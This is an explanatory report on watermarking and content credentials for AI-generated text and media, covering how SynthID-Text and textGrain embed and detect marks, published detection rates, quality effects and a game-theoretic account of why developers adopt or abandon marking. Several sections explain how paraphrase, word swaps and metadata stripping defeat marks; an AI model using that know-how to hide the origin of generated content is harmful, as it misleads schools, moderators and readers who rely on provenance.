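# Why AI developers adopt or abandon voluntary safety standards such as output marking

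## What output marking is and what adopting it involves

Output marking means putting a machine-readable sign into AI-generated text, images, audio or video so that other people can later tell where the content came from. Google has marked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, started marking text in the second half of 2026, after Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to require it.

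A voluntary standard is a practice that developers agree to or follow without being legally required to. Marking is voluntary wherever no law requires it, and even in Europe developers still decide a good deal, including which technique to use and who may check for the mark. Marking is also a burden on the developer, while most of the benefit goes to other people. It is therefore a good test of when companies will adopt a safety measure they could avoid, and whether they will keep it.

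### Watermarks and Content Credentials

Developers mark content in two ways, and often use both at once. Content Credentials are signed information about a file's origin, stored in the file's metadata. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group. According to C2PA (2025), a credential contains assertions, which are statements about the file such as "created" or "edited"; a claim, which ties those statements to whoever signs them; and a digital signature. Every credential must also include a "hard binding", which works like a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. If anybody changes the file afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches and the credential fails the check. Software that reads the credential also checks whether the signer appears under an authority on C2PA's trust list. A valid credential shows who signed the record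 and that nobody has tampered with it since, but C2PA does not promise that the signer told the truth.

Credentials are easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the causes. The loss can be accidental, since a screenshot creates a new file with no credential. Someone who wants to hide a file's origin can also delete the metadata before posting it. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) concludes that a missing credential is therefore grounds for suspicion only if nearly everything carries one, including ordinary photographs.

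A watermark is a mark in the content itself, such as a statistical pattern in word choices or a faint signal in the pixels of an image. Unlike a digital signature, which should break when someone alters the document, as Susser and colleagues put it, an AI watermark should survive a fair amount of alteration. An image watermark can survive a screenshot, and a text watermark stays in a paragraph that a user copies out of a chat window, where there is no file and so no metadata. However, a watermark usually holds much less information than a credential, often only that a particular system was probably involved.

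People remove text watermarks by rewriting the text. Light edits tend to leave enough of the pattern to detect, but heavy paraphrase, translation by another system, or mixing the passage into other writing can destroy it. A short excerpt may also contain too little of the pattern to detect.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then uses a random number to choose the next one. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" would both fit and the reader hardly cares which one appears. For choices like this, a watermark replaces the ordinary random number with one that depends on a secret key.

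SynthID-Text, a scheme from Google DeepMind, is the best documented example. Google runs it in Gemini, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, set out the procedure, which repeats for every token:

1. The system takes the last four tokens and the secret key and scrambles them together into a number, the seed.
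2. From the seed it gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin for each. It does this several times over, once for each round of a tournament.
3. It draws candidates from the model's own probabilities, repeats allowed. A tournament of three rounds needs eight candidates.
4. It pairs the candidates off. In each pair the one with the higher score goes through, and a coin toss settles ties. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

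Suppose that "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and that there is only one round, with two candidates. If the key scores "grey" 1 and "overcast" 0, then "grey" wins whenever the system draws it at least once, which is three times out of four. After a different run of four tokens the scores may be reversed, which favours "overcast". Averaged over many contexts, each word still appears half the time. Dathathri and colleagues prove that this holds whenever each match has exactly two candidates. With more candidates the mark is stronger, but the model's probabilities shift and the text gets worse. Google uses the version that preserves the probabilities, and found no significant difference in users' ratings when it tested the mark on live traffic.

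*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) contrasts SynthID-Text with an older family of schemes, in which the key sorts the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens and the system directly raises the probability of the favoured ones. OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, steers the choice of token, and a fixed budget limits how much.

### How a detector scores a passage

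A detector tests whether a piece of content carries a particular mark. The SynthID-Text detector needs the passage and the key, but not the language model. For each token in the passage, it recomputes the seed from the four preceding tokens and looks up the token's score under the key. It then averages the scores.

In unmarked text the words are chosen independently of the key, so the scores behave like coin tosses and average about 0.5. In marked text the average is higher because the tournament favours tokens that score 1. Whether a detector can tell the two apart depends on how much the average varies by chance, which decreases as the passage gets longer. A single coin-toss score has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average of *n* scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 divided by the square root of *n*. At 50 tokens this is 0.071, so if marking raises the average to 0.6, the increase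 is 1.4 standard deviations.

| Length of passage | Standard deviation of the average in unmarked text | Signal, in standard deviations | Marked passages above a 1% false-positive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.071 | 1.4 | about 18% |
| 200 tokens | 0.035 | 2.8 | about 70% |
| 400 tokens | 0.025 | 4.0 | about 96% |

The last column depends on the detection threshold the operator chooses. For a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that the detector wrongly reports 1% of unmarked items as marked, the threshold must be an average about 2.3 standard deviations above 0.5. Most marked passages of 50 tokens fall below that threshold, and nearly all marked passages of 400 tokens exceed it.

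The same arithmetic explains why rewriting weakens the signal so much. Each score depends on the token and the four before it, so one changed token spoils up to five scores. If somebody replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, only about 24% of the scores (0.75 to the fifth power) survive, and the signal at 400 tokens drops from 4.0 to roughly 1. OpenAI's scheme differs in its details but has a similar weakness. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the scheme catches about 80% of 200-token passages before any editing, and that detection falls to 17% once a quarter of the words change.

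Working systems are more complicated than the example. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds, which gives 30 scores per token, with each later round adding less than the one before. Google's released detector has two thresholds, so it can return "uncertain" as well as "watermarked" or "unwatermarked". The 1% error rate is also less reliable than it looks. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many schemes guarantee their error rate only on average over all possible keys, while a developer uses a single key. If nine keys in ten never flag human text and the tenth flags 10% of it, the average is 1%, but a developer with the tenth key wrongly flags 10% of human text. The detector that Google and Anthropic probably use avoids this problem by setting its threshold on a sample of unmarked text, but the threshold then holds only for text that resembles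 the sample. On Python code, every key that Dao and colleagues tried with this detector exceeded the advertised error rate.

### Why code and factual answers carry little signal

The key can affect the output only where the model could produce more than one token. In the one-round example, if both candidates are the same token, the key has no effect and the expected score stays at 0.5. If they differ, the winner's score is the higher of two coin tosses, which averages 0.75. The expected score is therefore 0.5 plus a quarter of the probability that the two candidates differ. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, that probability is one half and the expected score is 0.625.

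At a step where the model gives one token a probability of 95% and another 5%, the two candidates differ less than a tenth of the time, and the expected score is about 0.524. A passage made up entirely of such steps would need around 7,000 tokens to produce the same signal as the 400 tokens above.

Code and short factual answers leave little room for a mark because many steps allow only one correct choice. In code, the wrong symbol breaks the program. Anthropic's examples of factual answers are "2 + 2 =" and the title of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can follow. Comments inside a program leave more freedom and so carry more of the mark. Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two downloadable models and found detection on code close to chance. Proofread text also gives a weak signal, because the model supplies only the corrections. Images and audio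 offer far more room for variation, which is why Susser and colleagues call them relatively easy to watermark.

### Degrees of adoption

A company that says it has "adopted watermarking" may have done very little or a great deal. A developer defects when it stays out of a standard, weakens it or leaves it while others bear the burden of following it, and what counts as defection depends on how fully it had adopted the standard.

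| Degree of adoption | What the developer does | What defection looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing | Promises to mark, for example by signing a code or naming a date | Lets the date pass, or narrows the promise |
| Marking some products | Marks chosen media, products, regions or customers | Leaves out the products where marks matter most, or drops one it had covered |
| Marking by default everywhere | Marks all supported output, with no switch for the user | Adds an opt-out, releases a new model unmarked, or weakens the mark |
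| Offering a detector | Lets selected outsiders check content | Delays or narrows access, or sets the threshold so high that the tool rarely finds anything |
| Opening the detector to the public | Lets anyone check content | Withdraws the tool, or limits its use until it is no help |

A developer can be at several of these points at once, depending on the type of output and the region. OpenAI has a public tool that checks images and audio for its marks, but it has gone much less far with text. A July 2025 survey of company practice by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, listed OpenAI's text watermark as research that the company had not shipped. In October 2026, OpenAI said it would mark text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU and let business customers elsewhere switch the mark on (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark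 ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). Under the phased plan in OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), researchers get access to the text detector first.

Anthropic comes closest to marking text by default everywhere. According to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark covers supported models in all its products and wherever it offers Claude, and users cannot turn it off. However, some older models lack part of the coverage, and one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may not carry the mark reliably when a customer changes certain sampling settings. The worldwide scope may not be permanent, because Anthropic says it marks text worldwide only for lack of a durable way to limit the mark by region, and it is still looking at alternatives. Anyone can use its free checker for Content Credentials, but its text detector is in a private preview for regulators, journalists,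 fact-checkers, researchers and some others.

A developer can publish its marking method without giving the public a way to detect its marks. Google DeepMind released SynthID-Text as open-source code, as it had announced (Google DeepMind, 2024), so any developer can now add the mark to a model. But Google keeps Gemini's key, and the code cannot identify Gemini's text without it. A fully public detector would make marks easier to remove, because people could keep editing a text until the detector stopped finding the mark.

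Outsiders can see at once when a developer defects by missing a date or withdrawing a tool, but a weakened mark is much harder to spot. Nemecek and colleagues note that a developer has good reason to switch the watermark off where the model has little choice in what to write next, and that no developer discloses whether it does so, at what threshold or for how much of its output. If a detector finds no watermark in a block of Claude's code, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the cause is the limits of the method or a decision by the company.

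### Who pays and who benefits

The developer bears most of this burden. It builds the mark and the detector, keeps the keys safe, handles disputes over wrong verdicts and risks losing customers who dislike the mark. Users bear some of it too. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a communications team that uses Claude only to tidy up or translate a press release written by people, and ends up with a document that bears an AI signature. Anthropic says light proofreading leaves little for the watermark to attach to. A translation does carry the full mark, because Claude chooses every word.

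Output marking mostly benefits people other than the developer and its customers. Susser and colleagues describe moderators who must judge whether a post is genuine, musicians who compete with generated songs for listeners, and journals that receive generated papers. They also argue that marks are more useful for measuring how much synthetic content a platform holds than for identifying any one item as synthetic, much as health officials test wastewater to track a disease through a town. Economists call a benefit to people outside a deal a positive externality, and they usually expect companies to supply too little of it.

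Marking helps a developer serve business customers that have marking duties of their own under the EU law, and Anthropic offers them its detector for that purpose. But much of the value to everyone else depends on what rival developers do. A detector finds only marks made with its own key, so if four developers of equal size produced all the AI text on a platform and only one marked its output, the platform could detect at most a quarter of that text. Developers can avoid this limit for images and audio by sharing a scheme, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among Google's partners on SynthID. For text, each company still marks with its own key, and no detector checks for all the keys.

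## Listing what marking costs and earns a developer

Suppose a developer earns a margin of M a year from all its customers together. If it does not mark its output, it keeps M but runs a chance q of a sanction of size F, such as a fine or a lost contract, which costs it qF on average. If it marks, it loses a share L of its customers, pays c to run the system and gains b directly, for example through a better reputation. Marking leaves it better off when (1 − L)M + b − c is greater than M − qF, which simplifies to:

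b + qF > c + LM

In an invented example, a developer has a margin of $1 billion, and marking has running costs of $10 million and a direct gain of $15 million. Without the threat of a sanction, marking pays only if it drives away less than 0.5% of customers. A one-in-five chance of a $100 million fine for not marking adds $20 million to the expected benefit of marking, which raises that limit to 2.5%. Because M is so much larger than the other terms, small changes in L matter more than large changes in c.

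Whether the inequality holds can vary by product and region. Outside places with a marking law, qF is close to zero. A developer that has already built a mark for Europe would also pay little extra to run it elsewhere, so the decision there depends on whether b exceeds LM. OpenAI's decision to limit default marking to the EU suggests that it does not currently expect b to exceed LM elsewhere. According to Rijo, though, OpenAI described the regional approach as a way to learn from real-world use.

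Lost quality could be counted twice, so c covers whatever makes the product worth less to customers who stay, and L covers customers who leave, whether because the output got worse or because they dislike the mark.

### What marking does to quality

Marking adds little to a developer's computing costs. InfoQ (2026) reports that Claude's mark adds no tokens and no delay, and that Anthropic did not change its prices. It is harder to determine whether marking makes the output worse.

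In the largest test of whether marking lowers quality, Dathathri and colleagues at Google compared users' feedback on about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses and found no difference. A test of that size would probably have caught any drop in quality that ordinary users notice. But Google ran it on its own product and published only the overall result, so outsiders cannot tell whether some group, such as programmers, fared worse. Google tested only the probability-preserving version of SynthID-Text, which in theory cannot lower the quality of an individual answer, so the experiment was mostly a check that Google had built the system correctly.

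Nemecek and colleagues, who work at Case Western Reserve University rather than for a developer, ran a smaller but more transparent test in September 2026. They could not switch the mark off in Claude or Gemini, so they used the public SynthID-Text code on two open-weight models (models anyone can download), Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 open-ended questions, they generated a marked answer, an unmarked answer from the same random seed, and a second unmarked answer from a different seed. The second unmarked answer served as a control, because two ordinary runs of a model always differ somewhat and the mark matters only if it changes the text by more than that. They also decided in advance how small a difference had to be to count as no real change.

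The mark passed every check on prose. It changed perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for another model to predict, by 0.3% on both Gemma and Llama, within the 5% limit. Changing only the random seed changed perplexity by 1.5% on Llama. A language model that compared the answers without knowing which were marked rated most pairs as ties, and the marked answers had an overall win rate of 50.1% on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama.

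The results for code were less clear. The researchers ran 364 programming problems, ten times each, and counted how many programs passed their tests. On Gemma, 61.8% of marked programs passed, compared with 61.4% of unmarked ones. On Llama the figures were 60.7% and 63.8%, a loss of 3.1 points that chance does not easily explain. The older kind of watermark, which shifts the model's probabilities, does more harm to code, but an earlier study found that marking only the steps where the model has plenty of choice removes most of that harm.

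These results are also limited because both models are small by 2026 standards, the prompts were in English, a model rather than people judged the prose, and the settings may differ from those in Claude and Gemini.

Other evidence is less favourable. Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field and ran their own experiments in *SoK*, and concluded that watermarks' harm to usefulness was holding back deployment. The survey *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites work by Verma and colleagues in which watermarking made models less truthful, safe and helpful, and later work in which careful tuning undid some of the damage. Lasso Security, which sells AI security products, reports in *The Provenance Tax* that SynthID-Text changed how accurately six models called outside tools.

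All of these tests look at answers one at a time, so they miss a problem that appears only across several answers. When a user repeats a question, the same run of words leads to the same scores under the key, and the system favours the same next word. *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (Keyvan, 2026) notes that the supplement to Google's own paper acknowledges this problem, warning that the mark "could lower the overall quality of a system which generates many responses" and picks the best. Keyvan also describes a small test in which the consultant Natzir Turrado asked a marked model five times about a memorable trip to the coast. Four of the five answers opened in nearly the same way. Five answers are weak evidence, but the mechanism is real, and it affects anyone who retries for a new idea or repeats a question to see whether the answers agree. Developers can reduce the problem by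 varying the seed.

The quality part of c is therefore too small to measure for a single piece of prose. It may be more than zero for code, agents that use tools and repeated answers, and developers are best placed to measure it.

### How often detectors find the mark

In October 2026, OpenAI published a detection rate of 80% for textGrain on 200-token passages about psychology, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The rate rises to 95% at 400 tokens and is much lower on mathematics. Fan (樊, 2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (*China Science Daily*), reports that detection in 400-token texts fell from 92% to 66% when testers replaced one word in ten with a synonym, and to 17% when they replaced one in four. OpenAI also ran its Astra model on several benchmarks with the mark on and saw no practically important drop in performance.

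Independently measured detection rates for SynthID-Text are much lower. Nemecek and colleagues detected 39% of marked prose at 200 tokens and under 60% at 400. Detection was far worse for code, partly because 25% to 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the mark, and most of the rest were too short to carry a strong signal.

| Scheme and text | Who ran the test | Length in tokens | False-positive rate | Marked passages found |
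|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, prose from two small models | Nemecek and colleagues | 200 | 1% | 39% |
| SynthID-Text, prose from two small models | Nemecek and colleagues | 400 | 1% | 56% and 59% |
| textGrain, psychology | OpenAI | 200 | 1% | about 80% |
| textGrain, psychology | OpenAI | 400 | 1% | about 95% |
| textGrain, 10% of words swapped | OpenAI | 400 | 1% | 66% |
| textGrain, 25% of words swapped | OpenAI | 400 | 1% | 17% |
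| Keyrings, Mistral's Large 4 model | Mistral | 256 | 0.1% | 91–95% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the models, texts and detectors all differ. Nemecek and colleagues used a plain average of the scores, for instance, while Google also distributes a trained detector. Developers' comparisons also tend to favour their own schemes. OpenAI says that textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tried, including SynthID for text, but gave no figures. Two months later the French developer Mistral announced its own scheme, and Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* ranks that scheme ahead of both SynthID-Text and textGrain.

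A developer also has to choose between more varied answers and easier detection. In Gumbel-max, the older method on which Mistral builds, the key and the preceding words fully determine the next token. textGrain leaves part of the choice to chance, so repeated answers vary more. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) prove that this makes the mark harder to detect once people edit the text. In their model of a text of n tokens, the share of tokens that still carry the mark shrinks as n^−s, and the uncertainty in each next token shrinks as n^−u. For long texts, some detector can find a Gumbel-max mark whenever 2s + u is below 1. For textGrain in its basic form, s + u must be below 1/2. If s is 0.2 and u is 0.4, the Gumbel-max mark is detectable (0.8 is below 1) and the textGrain mark is not (0.6 is above 1/2).

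The two researchers also construct a scheme that keeps just as much randomness and stays detectable in a case where textGrain does not, so the weakness comes from textGrain's design, not from preserving variety. Still, a developer has an obvious reason to protect variety first, because paying customers notice repetitive answers, while a missed mark is a problem for a teacher or a moderator.

Detection in short passages matters because the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on marking AI content asks developers to mark text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, according to *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. At that length, the best published detection rate for textGrain is four passages in five, and the independent figure for SynthID-Text is two in five.

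### Costs that quality tests miss

A detector with a 1% false-positive rate still wrongly flags many people's writing when it checks a lot of text. Suppose a school checks 10,000 essays of 400 tokens each, and 1,000 of them are unedited ChatGPT output with the mark on. At the 92% detection rate, the detector correctly flags 920 essays and wrongly flags 90 of the other 9,000, so about 9% of the accusations are false. If the 1,000 students had each swapped a quarter of the words, it would catch only 170 of them and still wrongly flag 90 essays, so more than a third of the accusations would be false. OpenAI gave false accusations at scale as one of its reasons for withholding a text watermark in 2024.

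The developer can reduce false accusations by raising the detection threshold, but it then misses more marked text. The two errors harm different people. A false accusation can bring the developer a complaint, a news story or a lawsuit, while a missed mark rarely has consequences for the developer. A developer that considers only its own interests will therefore set the threshold high.

A detector can also mislead readers when it correctly finds a mark. Fan reports that text carries OpenAI's mark even when the user asked the model only to polish a sentence or two. The textGrain paper's first author, Li Xiang, told Fan that the method cannot distinguish such text from text written entirely by AI. Light proofreading leaves a weaker signal than heavy rewriting, and Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for such mixed text. The worry alone can drive away a developer's customers.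 In *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, Bergmann (2026) wrote for IBM that people feared Anthropic's mark would be a "scarlet letter" on anyone who uses AI, and argued that they had misunderstood how it works.

Running a detector takes little computing power, but it requires spending on staff and security. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) explains that an open detector helps people who want to remove the mark or craft text that falsely appears to carry it. A developer that restricts access must protect the keys, set thresholds and decide who may use the tool. OpenAI, for example, judges applications case by case.

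Handling disputes about the detector's results adds to the developer's work. The developer calibrates the detector, controls access to it and answers complaints, so a person whose essay the detector wrongly flags can appeal only to the company that made the mistake. This is unfair to that person, and it also leaves the developer to judge disputes between other parties, such as a student and a university. These disputes will increase as more people gain access to the detector.

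### What a developer gains

Reputation is the most obvious gain. A company can win credit with governments and the public by announcing that it marks its output. It gets most of that credit on the day of the announcement, before anybody can check how well the mark works.

Marks can also protect a developer from copying. A rival can send a model large numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Dang and colleagues describe watermarking as a way to catch this, since the developer can look for its mark in the text that the suspected copy produces. Marks can also help a developer clean its training data. Developers train on text from the web, which now includes a great deal of their own models' output, and training on too much of it can degrade later models. A developer can use its mark to find and remove some of its own output, but not rivals' output or text of its own that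 people have heavily rewritten. It could get both benefits without offering a public detector or telling anyone that it marks its output.

Marking also appeals to some business customers, either because they have marking duties of their own or because they want to know what their staff and suppliers generated with AI. OpenAI lets business customers choose whether to turn marking on, so it earns b from those who value it and loses almost none of the rest. But a customer who wants to pass off generated text as human can leave marking off.

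A firm that owns both a model and a social platform keeps some of the benefit of marking that would otherwise go to outsiders. Meta makes image, video and audio generators and also runs Facebook and Instagram. If marks help its moderators find fake accounts or stop poor generated music from driving listeners away, Meta benefits, whereas a company such as Anthropic would get nothing. Meta has developed marks for audio, images and video, and has used the audio one in its public products. But it can already keep records of what its own generators produce, so it stands to learn most from other companies' marks. A platform that earns advertising money from generated videos may also prefer to use marks for moderation and ranking without showing viewers a label.

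| Party | What it gains from marking | What it loses | What it would probably prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer without a platform | Reputation, protection from copying, sales to regulated businesses | Wary customers, work on disputes | Marks where a law or a buyer asks for them, and a detector with few users |
| Developer with a platform | The same, plus easier moderation | The same, and perhaps viewers who avoid labelled content | Marks from every rival |
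| Business customer | Help with its own legal duties | Its own writing may test as AI-made | A switch it controls |
| Individual user | Little, except as a reader of other people's text | Risk of suspicion | No mark on their own text |
| School, publisher or platform without a model | A way to find generated content | Wrong verdicts to deal with | Marks from everyone and an open detector |

### Whether cheap, symbolic marking pays best

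Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday argue that the incentives favour symbolic marking, in which a company announces a watermark, discloses little about it and avoids the expense of a system that outsiders can test. The inequality partly supports their argument. The reputational part of b hardly depends on how strong the mark is, while the cost of disputes and the number of wary customers both grow as detection improves.

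They support the argument with a small experiment on five samples of each type of content, using SynthID-Text for text and Meta's marks for audio, images and video. Detectors found the mark in 9 of 10 original texts and audio clips, but in only 1 of 20 after paraphrase, summary, added noise or a change of speed. For images and video, they found it in all 10 originals and 19 of 20 altered versions. The sample is tiny, and having another model paraphrase or summarise a text is a heavy edit. The results are also partial evidence against the charge that marking is symbolic. Meta built both the fragile audio mark and the sturdy image and video marks, which suggests that much of the weakness comes from the technical difficulty of marking each medium.

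Some developers have also done more than a purely symbolic strategy would require. OpenAI published the 17% figure, which makes its product look worse. Mistral is competing on detection rates. Anthropic marks output worldwide, so it risks losing customers in countries where no law requires marking.

The charge fits detectors better than marks. A developer gains almost nothing by weakening a mark that does no measurable harm to prose. Restricting access to the detector, however, helps it avoid disputes, embarrassing errors and the loss of customers who fear exposure. For text, the policy with the fewest drawbacks for a developer is therefore to mark a great deal and let few people check for marks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all do something close to this with their own products. Restricting access also has an innocent explanation, because an open detector helps people remove marks.

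Developers' refusal to release other information about their marks is better evidence of their motives than their refusal to release the detector. Nemecek and colleagues argue that a developer could release paired samples of output with the mark on and off, its error rates, and the point at which it stops marking predictable text. They say that producing the samples takes only a change of setting, and that publishing the settings would not make the mark easier to remove. In September 2026 they found no developer that had released paired samples. OpenAI has since made a partial disclosure by publishing its detection rates after editing, and has promised to release textGrain as open source.

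## Working out whether developers will mark alone, wait or move together

So far L, the share of customers that a developer loses by marking, has been a single number, but it depends on what rivals do. A customer who dislikes marked text will leave ChatGPT only if another product of similar quality offers unmarked text, so L is close to zero if every rival marks and may be large if none does. Each developer therefore has to estimate what its rivals will do before it can work out its own best choice.

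### Two developers who would both gain from marking

Suppose two developers each earn a margin of 100 a year. Marking brings each a direct gain of 2 after running costs (b − c in the earlier notation). If only one marks, it loses customers worth 10 a year to the other. The table gives one developer's earnings, and swapping the two developers' choices gives the other's.

| | Rival marks | Rival does not mark |
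|---|---|---|
| Developer marks | 102 | 92 |
| Developer does not mark | 110 | 100 |

If the rival marks, the developer earns 102 by marking and 110 by not marking. If the rival does not mark, the developer earns 92 by marking and 100 by not marking. The developer therefore earns 8 more by not marking, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so neither marks and each earns 100, when each would have earned 102 if both had marked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

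Trust does not solve the problem, because a developer that is completely sure its rival will mark still does better by not marking and taking the rival's unhappy customers. Something has to change the payoffs, such as an expected sanction of more than 8 a year for not marking, or the prospect that the rival will retaliate later. Nemecek and colleagues describe the same pressure in their paper on watermarking standards. They argue that early adopters risk losing users to competitors that don't mark, especially if users expect others to use the marks for moderation or to enforce intellectual property rights. They add that political uncertainty makes companies hesitate further, and note that the Trump administration revoked an executive order on AI in 2025 that had promoted watermarking.

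The two developers have a reason to seek an agreement only because of the small direct gain of 2. If marking instead left each developer 2 worse off after all its benefits, each would have 98 if both marked and 100 if neither did. They would then have no reason to seek an agreement, however much schools and platforms wanted one. An industry pact can solve a prisoner's dilemma because every developer gains if all of them comply, which would not be true in this case.

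### When marking pays only if both do it

Now suppose that each developer earns a further 10 if both of them mark.

| | Rival marks | Rival does not mark |
|---|---|---|
| Developer marks | 112 | 92 |
| Developer does not mark | 110 | 100 |

Marking is now the better reply to a rival that marks (112 against 110), and staying out is still the better reply to one that does not (100 against 92). Both marking and neither marking are stable, because in each case a developer that changes course alone loses money. Which of them comes about depends on what each developer expects. If it thinks its rival will mark with probability p, marking is worthwhile when

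112p + 92(1 − p) ≥ 110p + 100(1 − p)

which gives p ≥ 0.8. A developer that is only 75% sure of its rival stays out, even though both would earn 12 more by marking together. The bar is high because the two possible mistakes cost different amounts. Marking alone costs the developer 8, while staying out when the rival marks costs it only 2.

Announcements raise p less than one might hope, because a developer gains when its rival marks, whether or not it marks itself. It earns 112 instead of 92 if it marks, and 110 instead of 100 if it does not. It therefore wants its rival to believe it will mark, even if it has no plan to. The rival should give more weight to steps that are expensive to reverse, such as a mark already running in the product or a contract that promises one to business customers.

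The source of a shared gain of 10 is not obvious. One possibility is cleaner training data. If all developers marked their output and let each other check for marks, each could filter out its rivals' output as well as its own. Joint marking might also prevent stricter laws. But most of the benefit would still go to outsiders, so the shared gain is probably larger for a company that runs its own platforms, such as Meta. If Meta's gain were 20, it would need to be only 40% sure that its rival would mark too.

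The result also depends on how the gain builds up. In the table, it arrives only when both developers mark. Suppose instead that each developer that marks adds 5 to the earnings of both. Two developers that mark still earn 112 each, but a lone marker now earns 97 and its rival earns 115. Each developer again earns more by staying out, whether the other marks (115 against 112) or not (100 against 97). This restores the prisoner's dilemma, although the total gain from joint marking has not changed.

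How the benefit of marking grows as more developers adopt it depends on how the marks are used. The platform-wide measurement that Susser and colleagues favour gets a little more complete with each extra developer that marks. A teacher who wants to conclude that an unmarked essay is the student's own work needs nearly every developer to mark, so almost all of that benefit comes when the last few developers start marking. The teacher's use gives developers more reason to keep marking together, but only if some of the benefit reaches them.

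### How to tell which case applies

Here g is the direct gain b − c, T is the margin that moves to the rival when only one developer marks, and S is the gain to each when both mark. Marking changes a developer's earnings by g − T if the rival doesn't mark and by g − T + S if it does. The signs of these two numbers determine whether developers mark alone, wait or move together.

| Marking when the rival stays out | Marking when the rival marks | What to expect |
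|---|---|---|
| Pays | Pays | Each developer marks whatever the other does |
| Loses | Loses | Nobody marks without an outside push |
| Loses | Pays | Both mark or neither does, and a developer needs p of at least (T − g)/S |
| Pays | Loses | One developer marks and the other leaves it to do so |

An observer can judge a particular developer by asking whether it would mark its output if it knew that no rival would, and whether it would keep marking if it knew that every rival would too and no law required it. The developer's staff may not answer frankly, so its conduct in places without a marking law is better evidence than its statements.

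Google marked Gemini's text for about two years before Anthropic and OpenAI marked theirs, which suggests that marking alone benefited Google, or at least did it little harm. T was probably small, since ordinary users could not see the mark and the public could not check for it. OpenAI marks by default only in the EU, which suggests that it would lose money by marking elsewhere. It is harder to tell whether it would still lose money if its rivals marked too. If OpenAI is only waiting for rivals to mark, it should extend its default as more of them join Anthropic in marking worldwide. If it keeps the regional limit even then, not marking outside the EU is probably its best choice whatever they do. A few months of evidence cannot settle this. Anthropic's choice is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company did not choose worldwide marking for its own sake.

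### Why developers wait even when they favour marking

In the examples both developers choose at the same moment, but in reality one can go first while the other watches. With a shared gain of 10, a rival that sees the first developer mark will follow, because it gets 112 by marking and 110 by not marking. The first developer can foresee this, so it should go ahead. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether an industry can get trapped in an inferior standard when a better one is available. They found that it cannot if the firms have identical preferences and complete information, but that it can if information is incomplete, which they called "excess inertia".

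Using the same numbers, suppose the first developer is unsure whether its rival would follow, because the rival may have more wary customers. It earns 112 if the rival follows, 92 if not, and 100 if nobody moves, so going first is worthwhile if the chance of being followed is at least 40%. When both chose at once, it needed to be 80% sure that the rival would mark, so marking is easier to start when developers can see each other's moves. But the developer could also wait for its rival to start. If there is an even chance of that, waiting earns 106 on average, and the developer should lead only if it is at least 70% sure that the rival would follow. So two developers that both privately favour marking can each wait for the other indefinitely.

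Waiting is even more attractive if developers can learn from the first mover's experience. Suppose nobody knows whether customers mind marks, and it is equally likely that no customers will leave a developer that marks alone or that customers worth 20 will. A one-year trial costs the first mover 8 on average, since it gains 2 in the good case and loses 18 in the bad one. In the bad case it drops the mark and, at best, its customers come back. In the good case it earns 2 a year from then on, which is 1 a year on average across both cases, so the trial takes eight years to pay for itself. A rival that watches learns the same thing without taking that risk. Every other developer can now learn from Anthropic's worldwide marking in this way.

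### Tipping points among many developers

With more than two developers, a few early adopters can sometimes bring in the rest. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, studied why better security spread slowly on the internet. In their model, each user pays a fixed cost to adopt a technology and gets a benefit that grows as others adopt it. A group can adopt step by step only if there is some order in which every member gains by joining those who adopted earlier. Nobody joins while the share of adopters is below a tipping point, and above it the rest follow without help.

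The tipping point depends on how the benefit grows with adoption. Suppose full adoption is worth 3 to each user and adopting costs 1. If the benefit rises in proportion to the share of adopters, the tipping point is one third. Ozment and Schechter prefer a formula in which early adopters add the most. The benefit at share x is ln(1 + Qx), where Q is about 19 in this example, and the tipping point is about 9%. Getting a tenth of users to adopt would therefore be enough under the second assumption but not the first. If the main benefit of marks is certainty about unmarked text, late adopters add the most, and the tipping point is probably well above a third.

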